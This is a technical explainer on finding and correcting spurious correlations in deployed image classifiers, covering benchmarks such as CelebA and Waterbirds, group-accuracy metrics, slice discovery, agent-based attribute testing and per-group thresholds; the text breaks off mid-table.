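# Removing spurious correlations from a deployed image classifier without bias labels or model parameters

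## The problem and the kinds of access that remain

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from training data, a large set of images labeled with their correct classes. The classifier can come to rely on anything in those images that helps predict the class, whether or not it relates to what the class means. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and a class that holds in the training data but does not define the class. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) cites a medical case in which models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays performed much worse when cues such as hospital tags were absent.

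Many people who discover a fault like this cannot retrain the classifier because they bought it from a vendor or call it over the internet. Their remaining options depend on how much of the classifier they can access and what they know about the cue.

### Blond hair in CelebA

The usual example is hair colour in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 attributes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used 162,770 of them to train a classifier to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of these show blond men, the rarest of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. A male face is therefore good evidence against blond hair in this collection, although being male is not part of what "blond" means. Gender here is the *bias attribute*, the variable behind the spurious correlation, and a *bias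 label* is its recorded value for one image.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training images, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. Every image counts equally in that average. Blond men are 0.85% of the images, so a classifier could misjudge all of them and still be right 99.15% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but in its worst group, blond men, it classified only 41.1% correctly, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

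Accuracy on the training images did not reveal the problem either. The same network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, because it was large enough to fit the rare images individually. When the researchers penalised large parameters heavily enough to prevent this, accuracy in the worst group fell to 40.4% on the training images and 37.8% on the test images. Average test accuracy was still 95.8%.

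Since the hair is in plain view, it may seem odd that gender gets any weight at all. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a small linear model in which one can compute the weight exactly. Each image has a core feature (think of the hair), which points to the right class with probability $p$, and a shortcut (gender), which points to the right class with probability $\rho$ in the training data. Given the class, the two are independent. Logistic regression on unlimited data then gives them votes of

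$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose bad lighting and hats make the core feature right only 90% of the time, while the shortcut is right 95% of the time. Their votes, measured in log-odds, are 2.20 and 2.94, so the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Training has met its objective, because on images from the same source a classifier that ignored the shortcut would drop from 95% accuracy to 90%. But the classifier mislabels the images where the shortcut points the wrong way, and it makes more errors if such images become more common after deployment.

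A cleaner core feature helps, but even when that feature is always right, gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that trains networks) tends towards a solution that also uses the shortcut. Newer training runs show the same weakness. In November 2026, Alavi's ResNet-50 reached 44.8% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training on CelebA.

### Groups and the three measures

A *group* is the set of all images that share one class and one value of the bias attribute. Blond men are a group, and the hair task has four. *Bias-aligned* images follow the spurious correlation, as blond women and dark-haired men do; *bias-conflicting* images, such as those of blond men, go against it. Write $Y$ for the set of classes, $B$ for the set of values of the bias attribute, and $\mathrm{Acc}(y,b)$ for the share of images in group $(y,b)$ that the classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the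 lowest of these shares,

$$\min_{y\in Y,\; b\in B} \mathrm{Acc}(y,b),$$

and average group accuracy is their plain mean, in which every group counts equally whatever its size:

$$\frac{1}{|Y|\,|B|}\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{b\in B}\mathrm{Acc}(y,b).$$

The equalized-odds gap compares the values of the bias attribute within each class. For an attribute with two values, $b^0$ and $b^1$, Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024), in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, compute it as

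$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\left|\mathrm{Acc}(y,b^0)-\mathrm{Acc}(y,b^1)\right|.$$

Their uncorrected CelebA hair classifier has an average group accuracy of 82.39%, a worst-group accuracy of 46.13% and a gap of 22.06 points. The gap is a mean over two classes, so the differences between men and women in the two classes add up to about 44 points. Because no group can score above 100%, the average and worst-group accuracies imply that at least 37 of those points come from the blond class. The classifier is about equally accurate on dark-haired men and dark-haired women, but much less accurate on blond men than on blond women.

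Average group accuracy is easy to confuse with ordinary average accuracy, which weights each group by its number of images. The weighting explains most of the gap between the 82.39% average group accuracy here and the 94.8% ordinary average accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues, whose classifier did about as badly on its worst group. A vendor who quotes "95% accurate" has almost certainly used the ordinary average.

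The gap takes its name from *equalized odds*, a fairness condition that holds when, among images of the same true class, the prediction does not depend on the bias attribute. Formulas for the departure from it vary. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, work with the differences between men and women in false-positive rate and in false-negative rate, and report a gap of 0.5299 for a blond-hair classifier with 95.63% accuracy. With two classes these are the same differences in accuracy under other names, but a formula that adds them gives twice the value of one that averages them. Gaps from two papers are comparable only after a look at both formulas. (Which measure to prefer is a matter for the section on testing.)

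### The task, stated formally

Zhang and colleagues state the problem most clearly. The makers of a deployed classifier $\mathcal{M}$ trained it on a large dataset $\mathcal{D}_L$. A user can send it an image $\mathbf{x}$ and receive $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{x})$, a list of *scores*, where the $j$-th score is the probability that the image belongs to class $j$. The user has neither $\mathcal{D}_L$ nor the parameters, and cannot change the classifier. The user does have a *calibration set*, a collection of other images that is far smaller than $\mathcal{D}_L$. Each entry is a triple $(\mathbf{x}, y, b)$ of an image, its class and its bias label. The goal is an output that does not depend on the bias-related information in the image and still predicts the class accurately. Zhang and colleagues try to achieve this by subtracting from the scores an estimate of the bias attribute's contribution.

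The "small" calibration set in the main experiments is a sixth of each dataset's training images, or about 27,000 photographs with gender labels for CelebA. Zhang and colleagues also try a set of about 160.

The word "independent" also needs a careful definition. If women in a population are more often blond than men, a perfect hair classifier will call women blond more often, and its output will legitimately correlate with gender. Demographic parity, which requires the same share of "blond" predictions for both genders, would penalise this classifier. Equalized odds would not, because it compares only people with the same true hair colour. Zhang and colleagues measure their results by equalized odds, which is the sensible reading of their goal.

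### What "no bias labels" can mean

The formal statement includes a bias label for every calibration image but none for the images that arrive later. This is the weakest sense in which a method can work "without bias labels", but it already rules out corrections that apply a different threshold to each group at test time, since these need to know the group of every new image.

Often the calibration set has no bias labels either, but people know or strongly suspect what the bias attribute is. Someone who suspects the background can swap backgrounds and see whether the output changes, or pay an annotator to label images for an afternoon. Li and colleagues propose a training method that needs only the number and types of spurious cues, not a record of which images contain which cues.

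The hardest case is when nobody has named the spurious attribute. Alavi notes, drawing on earlier work, that two causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data yet differ in which feature will keep predicting the class after deployment. More data of the same kind therefore cannot settle whether hair or gender is the feature to trust. Settling it requires outside information, whether a label, an edited image or an assumption. A common assumption is that networks learn the spurious cue more easily than the real one, so the images a simple classifier gets wrong are mostly bias-conflicting. This is often true of the benchmarks, but it is harder to know whether it holds for a particular vendor's classifier.

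Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, sort eight training methods by what they require: two need bias labels, three need only the type of bias, and three need neither. But even a method that trains without labels can still depend on them when researchers choose its settings. Basu, Mallick and Babu, in *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks*, assume no knowledge of the bias attribute, yet they select their final model on a small validation set in which all groups are equally large. The set has no annotations, but balancing it seems to require knowing the groups. Lee and colleagues make this objection to balanced validation sets in general. They propose using an unbalanced set instead and computing the harmonic mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, but this still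 requires knowing which validation images conflict. Anyone judging a "label-free" correction should therefore ask how its developers tuned it.

### How much of the classifier is within reach

Most research on spurious correlations assumes that the researcher has full access to the model's parameters and can retrain the whole network or just its last layer.

The next level down is access to *gradients*, which measure how a small change anywhere in the computation would raise or lower the output. Gradients make it possible to learn how to alter the classifier's input without changing the classifier. Wang and colleagues freeze the deployed classifier and train a second network to alter each image slightly, using gradients passed back through the frozen classifier. Computing gradients normally requires having the network on one's own machine, so what separates this level from the one above is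 usually permission to change the network. For example, a hospital may have a certified medical model on its own server but not be allowed to modify it.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers by which a network represents an image before the final classification step. Basu and colleagues study users who receive embeddings from a frozen network, often through a paid online interface, and train their own classifier on them. This level of access has no clear place in the ranking because such a user can build a new classifier but may never see the scores of an existing one.

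With access to *scores*, as Zhang and colleagues assume, a user can distinguish a "dark hair" prediction at 51% from one at 99%, and can change the first without changing the second. When the service returns the *winning class only*, the user cannot tell them apart. Wang and colleagues had only this second kind of access when they uploaded about 20,000 CelebA photographs to two commercial face-analysis services. Alibaba's service returned 0 or 1 for smiling, and Baidu's returned "none", "smile" or "laugh". Both were right about 90% of the time, with an equalized-odds gap of about 0.1 between men and women.

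*Black-box access* means the ability to send images and read outputs without seeing parameters or gradients, so it covers the last three levels. Basu and colleagues use the term for access to embeddings, Zhang and colleagues for access to scores, and Wang and colleagues for access to commercial services that return a class name. A method described as black-box can therefore be useless to someone whose black-box access doesn't include the outputs it needs.

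Model access and the availability of bias labels vary independently. A hospital that sees only a classifier's scores may have excellent records of its own patients, while a company that has access to every parameter may not know what is misleading its classifier.

| Scale | Level | Everyday case | Setting studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Parameters | A retailer trained its own product-photo classifier and still has the network | Sagawa and colleagues |
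| Model access | Gradients | A clinic runs a certified skin-lesion model on its own computers and may not alter it | Wang and colleagues |
| Model access | Embeddings | A museum buys image embeddings from a cloud provider and trains its own sorter on them | Basu and colleagues |
| Model access | Scores | A hospital uses a vendor's scan reader that displays a probability for each finding | Zhang and colleagues |
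| Model access | Winning class only | A firm calls a face-analysis service that returns "smiling" or "not smiling" | Wang and colleagues, on commercial services |
| Bias labels | In the calibration set only | Hospital staff have marked which of 500 old scans show a hospital tag; new scans arrive unmarked | Zhang and colleagues |
| Bias labels | None, but the attribute has a name | Radiologists suspect the tag, but nobody has marked any scans | Li and colleagues |
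| Bias labels | None, and the attribute has no name | The scan reader does badly on one clinic's patients and nobody knows why | Basu and colleagues |

### Four benchmarks

Of the four datasets that recur throughout this literature, only CelebA has a correlation that nobody designed. The link between hair colour and gender comes from the celebrities in its photographs, and the 0.85% share of blond men is the simplest measure of its strength. Zhang and colleagues also use CelebA for big noses and attractiveness, because these two attributes and blond hair correlate most strongly with gender.

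The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the bias attribute is the background. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Baseline accuracy on Waterbirds varies widely. With ordinary training of a ResNet-50, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% when they trained to the end and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data, and Alavi's recent runs reached 74.1%. Much of a correction's reported 30-point gain may therefore come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

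Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, where each digit has its own colour in most of the training images. Researchers can set the strength of the correlation as they like. Basu and colleagues use 90% and 99.5%. Lee and colleagues vary the share of bias-conflicting training images, and the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on an unbiased test set climbs steeply with it:

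| Bias-conflicting share of training images | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.61% |
| 1% | 49.87% |
| 2% | 66.84% |
| 5% | 81.56% |
| 20% | 92.77% |

At 20%, ordinary training beat all eight debiasing methods in the comparison. A result on Coloured MNIST is hard to interpret without the strength of the correlation, and a mild spurious correlation may not be worth correcting with existing methods.

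UrbanCars has two bias attributes, the background and a second object. Li and colleagues pasted cars onto urban or country backgrounds and added an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car itself as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Background and object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of one another, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports 8,000 training images, so neither matches in about 20 of them. The test set is balanced over the eight groups, but the supplement gives its size as 500 images and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) as 1,000. That leaves at most 125 images per group, which makes worst-group figures noisy.

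Alavi's voting rule shows why two cues are so much worse than one. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a vote of 2.94, so two such cues together have 5.89. The car's own appearance would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to outvote both. With ordinary training, Alavi's classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% on UrbanCars.

How biased a classifier becomes depends heavily on what the network already represented well, as well as on the strength of the correlation in the data. Basu and colleagues froze one large pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings for two of these benchmarks. Without any correction, worst-group accuracy was 88.01% on Waterbirds but 6.71% on CelebA hair colour.

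## Finding the cue the classifier relies on

Someone who has a deployed classifier and images with class labels can find out what is misleading the classifier without bias labels. The usual procedure is to collect the classifier's errors, look for something that many of them share, and then change only that thing in a number of images to see whether the scores change. The early steps need only the predicted class, but the last step works much better with scores.

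### Sorting the errors

A classifier's errors are hard to interpret without comparing them with its correct predictions from the same class. Suppose a calibration set has the same mix as the Waterbirds training data, so that of 1,000 waterbirds, 950 have water behind them and 50 have land. If the classifier recognises 96% of the waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, it misses 38 on water and 20 on land. Land is therefore behind 34% of the missed birds but only 3% of the recognised ones, which suggests that the background affects the predictions. Someone who looked only at the errors might overlook this, because most of the missed birds are on water.

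That comparison is easy for someone who already suspects the background. *Slice discovery* is for people who suspect nothing in particular. A slice is a set of images that share some attribute, and the aim is to find slices where the classifier does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, begin by computing an embedding $z_i$ of each image with a separate network such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar embeddings. They then fit a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from $k$ overlapping clusters. Each cluster $S_j$ has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true classes $y$ and its own mix of predicted classes $\hat y$. The fit maximises

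$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

A large $\gamma$ groups images by the kind of error the classifier makes on them, while a small one groups them by appearance. To name a cluster, the program subtracts the class's average embedding from the cluster's and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

All of this works with only the classifier's predicted class. Users also lose little without access to its internals. On ordinary photographs, embeddings from a separate model gave better clusters than the classifier's own activations, although the difference was much smaller for spurious correlations.

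Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known weak slice, and it identified 36% of the slices. For spurious correlations in natural images, simply sorting the images by true class and predicted class worked better than their mixture model. A strong spurious correlation affects the two kinds of error in opposite ways. For example, land is over-represented behind the waterbirds that the classifier misses, and water is over-represented behind the landbirds that it mistakes for waterbirds. Comparing these two groups of images may be enough to find the cue without a clustering algorithm.

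Results from chest X-rays also suggest that clustering adds only a little. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained classifiers to detect collapsed lungs on data in which most images showing tubes or other devices had no collapse. The classifiers did badly on collapsed lungs with a device in view. Without clustering, 47% of the misclassified images belonged to the pattern the researchers had planted. Among the ten most typical images of a cluster, the figure was 57%, or 64% when the embeddings also covered the scan's metadata. This gain is probably too high, because the researchers reported the best of up to five clusters, and picking it required knowing which pattern they had planted.

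This method of naming the cue is useful to any hospital that keeps written reports. For each word, the method takes the average weight in the reports of misclassified images and subtracts the average weight in the reports of correctly classified images of the same class. The highest-scoring words, such as "tube" and "line", consistently referred to the devices.

Error sorting ignores the scores, and it is of no use when there are hardly any errors. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, use the scores instead, in a method called DebiAN. They take images of a single class and train a second network, the discoverer, to divide them into two groups between which the classifier's confidence differs as much as possible. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of image $i$, and $q_i$ for the discoverer's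 probability that the image belongs to the first group. The discoverer minimises

$$-\log\left|\frac{\sum_i q_i\,p_i}{\sum_i q_i}-\frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}\right|.$$

A further penalty on unequal groups keeps the discoverer from putting every image into one group. The penalty is poorly suited to data in which bias-conflicting images are as rare as blond men in CelebA, a trade-off that Li, Hoogs and Xu acknowledge. Since the formula contains the classifier's scores but not its gradients, black-box access to scores should be enough. However, the researchers train the discoverer on the classifier's own training images, and an outside user would have to use the calibration set instead. When they applied DebiAN to a gender classifier, the two groups differed in how much hair was visible.

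### From a cluster to a hypothesis

Someone still has to say what the images in a cluster have in common, and people are not very good at this. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed clusters of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object recognition network was failing. They then found images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for the class. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct.

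| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Clusters from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically clear.

Even when at least 15 of the 20 images on display matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the algorithms' clusters. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause this, because an algorithm that looks for errors will pick the failures out of a group and leave out the successes. It can therefore produce a cluster full of missed broccoli on pizza even if the network recognises most broccoli on pizza. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters.

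A hypothesis about the cue needs checking against every available image that fits it, including the ones the classifier got right. Some newer methods build in this check by proposing an attribute before grouping the images. According to *HiBug2* (2025), methods that cluster images first and name the clusters afterwards often produce groups with no clear common feature. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads sentences associated with the classifier's behaviour and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, the method then collects the images of the class that lack it and compares their error rate with that of the whole class. If the classifier misses waterbirds pictured without water far more often than waterbirds in general, it may be relying on water.

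### Changing only the suspected cue

The evidence so far is only a correlation. The waterbirds on land may also be smaller in the picture or half hidden by grass. To rule out such explanations, the user edits the background of an image without changing the bird, then sends both versions to the classifier. The edited version is called a counterfactual. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept per image, since otherwise nobody can tell which change affected the score. The change should also be large enough to see, because faint noise can flip a classifier's answer without showing whether it relies on the background.

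Comparing logits is better than comparing probabilities. Suppose that replacing water with grass lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 98% to 80% in one photograph and from 60% to 11% in another. Both changes lower the logit by about 2.5, so the background had the same influence in both cases, even though the second drop in probability is much larger. A user who sees only the predicted class would notice only the second change, so they need many images close to the borderline and have to count how often the prediction changes.

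Cutting out a bird and pasting it onto a new scene leaves edges and alters the lighting, and a classifier may react to those. Pasting a bird from one water scene onto another is a useful control, because it shows how much of the change in the classifier's output comes from the editing.

### An agent that runs the experiments

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues use a language model to carry out the whole procedure. Their agent, SAIA, receives a classifier and the name of a class, and writes short programs that call a fixed set of tools. With these it can get the classifier's score for an image, fetch the highest-scoring images from a large collection, generate a picture from a text prompt, edit a picture, and summarise what several pictures have in common. It proposes and tests attributes until it reaches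 a conclusion, such as that the classifier recognises teddy bears mainly in educational settings.

To test the conclusion, a separate copy of the language model then writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty show the object, but only the first ten show the suspected attribute. An image generator produces the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent gets the results back and starts another round. In the teddy bear example, the pictures that scored high showed children playing with the bear, so the agent narrowed its conclusion. The agent gets at most ten rounds, and most runs stop after two to four. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

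SAIA needs the classifier's scores because its experiments and test depend on small differences between them. It doesn't need parameters, gradients, training data or a calibration set.

To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 recognition systems with a known dependence, for example a bus detector whose score drops unless the bus is red. They gave GPT-4 the true dependence and two descriptions of it, one from SAIA and one from a competing method, and asked which was closer. When the dependence was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor. No difference would give 50%, so SAIA's advantage is real but modest. The comparison doesn't measure how often SAIA's description was right.

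A smaller experiment, in which each system depended on two attributes, is easier to interpret. When a system needed both attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four cases out of five. When either attribute was enough, it found both in one case out of five. For a bench detector that responded to wood or to beaches, it concluded that the detector preferred traditional park benches in natural settings. The agent tends to stop once it has found something that works, which is a concern for classifiers like those trained on UrbanCars, where the background and the second object each raise the score separately. After finding one cue, it is probably worth searching again with that cue held constant. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so a version built on a newer model might well do better.

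Because the test pictures are synthetic, the researchers repeated some findings on real photographs. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 in real pictures with a crosswalk, the attribute SAIA had named, and 0.07 in pictures without one. CLIP's average score for "teacher" was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without, a smaller gap than the 0.05 found on generated pictures. An effect found on generated images therefore needs to be checked on real ones before anyone corrects for it.

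### Concepts and gradients

A user who can run the network on their own machine can look for the cue inside it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* without using bias labels or changing any parameters. They need a set of images with class labels, including some that the network misclassifies.

Their method first breaks the network's internal representation into parts. For each class, they take the images that the network assigns to it, cut patches out of them, and run the patches through the network up to the last layer before the classification step. Each patch then corresponds to a list of activations, none of them negative. With one patch per row these lists form a matrix $A$, which the researchers approximate by a product of two smaller matrices that also have no negative entries:

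$$A \approx UW^{\top}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a *concept*, a pattern of activations that recurs across patches, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. Because the entries of $U$ and $W$ cannot be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them recognisable. In the Waterbirds network, one concept responded to dense vegetation and another to open water.

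Next comes the gradient step. Take a misclassified image with activations $a$, and let $L$ be the loss with respect to its correct class. The researchers move the activations in the direction that reduces the loss,

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,$$

with a large step size $d$ of 20,000, and set any negative values to zero. The network itself stays as it was. They then express both $a$ and $a'$ in terms of the concepts and note which concepts have appeared or disappeared.

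What should one expect to see? A waterbird that the network missed is still a waterbird, so the features of the bird are presumably already active, and the step mostly adds water. A landbird that the network took for a waterbird has few waterbird features to remove, so the step mostly removes water. Let $E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ be the share of missed images of the class in which a concept appears, minus the share in which it disappears. Let $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ be the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the concept disappears, minus the share in which it appears. The bias score of the concept is the average,

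$$S = \tfrac12\,(E_{\mathrm{FN}} + E_{\mathrm{FP}}).$$

A water concept might appear in 70% of the missed waterbirds and disappear from 60% of the images wrongly classified as waterbirds. If it never disappears from the first group or appears in the second, it scores 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat every concept that scores above 0.55 as a bias concept.

The researchers chose the threshold using Waterbirds, where outlines of the birds let them measure how much of each concept's most typical patches was background. The average was above 80% for concepts that scored more than 0.55. So this is another label-free method whose settings depend on knowledge of the bias. They used the same settings on CelebA, which is a fairer test. On Coloured MNIST, the same kind of check would have suggested a threshold closer to 0.7.

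To test whether the flagged concepts matter, Vitry and colleagues subtract them from each new image's activations, rescale what remains to the original length and have the network classify the result. For comparison, they remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The figures below are worst-group accuracies over ten runs, with standard errors.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|
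| Unchanged network | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 43.4 ± 2.5% |
| Flagged concepts removed | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 53.8 ± 4.1% |
| Random concepts removed | 43.7 ± 8.5% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

On Waterbirds, this is good evidence that the method found what was misleading the network. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. The CelebA result is weaker than it looks, because random removal gave such scattered results that the method's 8-point advantage could easily be chance, and the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender. Their typical patches showed hair, lips and eye make-up. The visual cues to gender are spread over the whole face, so a method that works with patches can only pick up some of them.

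On Coloured MNIST, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%, possibly because colour and shape shared the same concepts. Even networks trained on unbiased digits had one or two flagged concepts on average, and removing those lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4%. Anyone who uses the method should therefore inspect the patches before removing any concepts. Even on Waterbirds, the method's 63.8% is well below the 86.7% to 92.9% that Vitry and colleagues quote for retraining methods that use bias labels, although those figures come from a larger network.

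Someone who only receives the classifier's scores cannot use this method, because it reads activations from the middle of the network, computes gradients there and, for the correction, puts altered activations back in.

### What class labels cannot settle

If every waterbird in the available images is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier could label them all correctly from the background, leaving no errors to sort. It would also be impossible to tell from the images and labels whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or the scenery. Swapping the backgrounds gets around this, but only because the person editing the images has already decided that a waterbird on grass is still a waterbird. Experiments can show which cue the classifier uses, but whether that cue is spurious depends on what the class is supposed to mean.

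As Alavi's point about rival causal accounts suggests, the problem remains when cue and class sometimes disagree. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this for data that come from several *environments*, meaning sources such as different hospitals, when nobody has recorded which image came from which source. The hope had been that a learning algorithm could recognise the true feature by its *invariance*: its relation to the class stays the same in every environment, while that of a spurious cue varies. Their counterexample has two classes and two features, which one can think of as the shape and the colour of a digit. In the pooled data, the features agree with the class this often:

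| | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The same pooled data could have arisen in at least two ways. In the first case, shape agrees with the class 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so colour is spurious. In the second case, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, so shape is spurious. The general theorem shows that for any such pooled data in which the spurious features carry information about the class, a different division into invariant and spurious features would have generated exactly the same images and labels.

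Lin and colleagues then built both versions from handwritten digits and tested on images where the spurious feature matched the class only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant training, environments recorded | 66.4% | 84.7% |

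Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so an ordinarily trained network relies on it in both, although it is spurious in only one. EIIL starts from such a network and assumes that it has learned the spurious cue, so it turns away from colour in both cases. It scores 67.2% where colour is spurious and 17.8% where colour is the right cue, so the higher score doesn't show that EIIL can identify the spurious cue. Only the method that uses recorded environments does well on both.

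*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes a similar argument for data such as molecules. If the spurious feature predicts better than the true feature in one environment and worse in another, the two can predict equally well once the data are pooled, and an algorithm then cannot tell them apart. Two methods that tried to infer the environments did worse than ordinary training.

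So every method that works without bias labels brings in some outside assumption, whether or not its developers mention it.

| Method | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | The outside embedding represents the cue, and a person can tell whether it belongs to the class | The cue is invisible in the embedding |
| DebiAN | The split with the largest difference in confidence follows a spurious cue | The low-confidence images are merely blurred or hard |
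| SAIA | The language model thinks of the cue, and someone judges whether it is legitimate | The cue is unusual, or a second one hides behind the first |
| EIIL | The ordinarily trained network relies on the spurious cue, ideally on nothing else | The network already uses the right feature |
| Learning from Failure | Networks learn the spurious cue more easily than the real feature | The real feature is the easier one |
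| ZIN | Extra data, such as the date or place of each image, track changes in the spurious correlation | The correlation is the same everywhere |
| Vitry and colleagues | Missed images still contain the real features of the class | A hat covers the blond hair |

EIIL assumes that the starting network relies on the spurious feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proves that the inferred environments differ most when the network uses only that feature. This guarantee does not hold when the network uses a mixture of features, although the method still worked on Waterbirds.

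The limit does little harm when the classes are birds or hair colours, since everybody knows what those classes mean. It matters more when a program chooses the cue by itself, or when even experts don't know whether the cue is spurious. For example, a faint texture in a scan might be an early sign of disease or an artefact of the scanner.

### A cue nobody would look for

Knowing what a class means also doesn't help if nobody thinks of the cue. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing, focal length and exposure all alter an image slightly, mostly in ways that people cannot see. The study found that these traces correlate with what the picture shows. In LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths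 than pictures of plots of land, as one would expect, since football photographers stand far from the action.

The link between a cue and a class can be very weak in ordinary data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and classes was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to JPEG traces, but their training also differed in other ways.

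In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training images, varying the share that received their class's setting. As that share rose, the trained networks got worse at classifying the original test images and better at classifying test images compressed with the same scheme. When every training image had its class's setting, the network's embeddings separated images by compression much more than by content. These networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, which the researchers had not manipulated. They had apparently learned to detect faint pixel-level traces in general.

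A vendor might collect healthy scans from one clinic and diseased scans from another whose software saves files differently. The classifier could then rely on that difference. Looking through the errors wouldn't reveal this cue, and neither would a language model's description of them. The files' metadata might, if it survives, which is a reason to include it when clustering errors. A more direct test, which needs only the classifier's scores, is to save the same image at several compression levels and see whether its score changes.

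These traces also complicate the editing test described above. An editing program usually recompresses the image when saving it, so the edited image differs from the original in its compression as well as in the edit. Passing the original through the same program and saving it with the same settings fixes this. Generated images don't avoid the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same high-quality settings, and the networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs.

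Users who receive embeddings can partly fix this problem with a single linear layer on top of the frozen network, trained to hide the JPEG settings while staying close to the original embeddings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces, and class accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

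## Adjusting decisions by group, known or inferred

Once the spurious cue is known, the simplest correction is to change only the threshold that turns a score into a decision. If a hair classifier gives blond men scores that are too low, a user can lower the threshold for men. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose such thresholds from the classifier's outputs and a calibration set with class and bias labels, without access to the network's internals.

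### One threshold per group

Take a classifier that answers "blond" when its score exceeds 0.5, and suppose that the calibration set gives these (invented) rates:

| Rule | Blond people recognised | Dark-haired people called blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women, threshold 0.50 | 85% | 10% |
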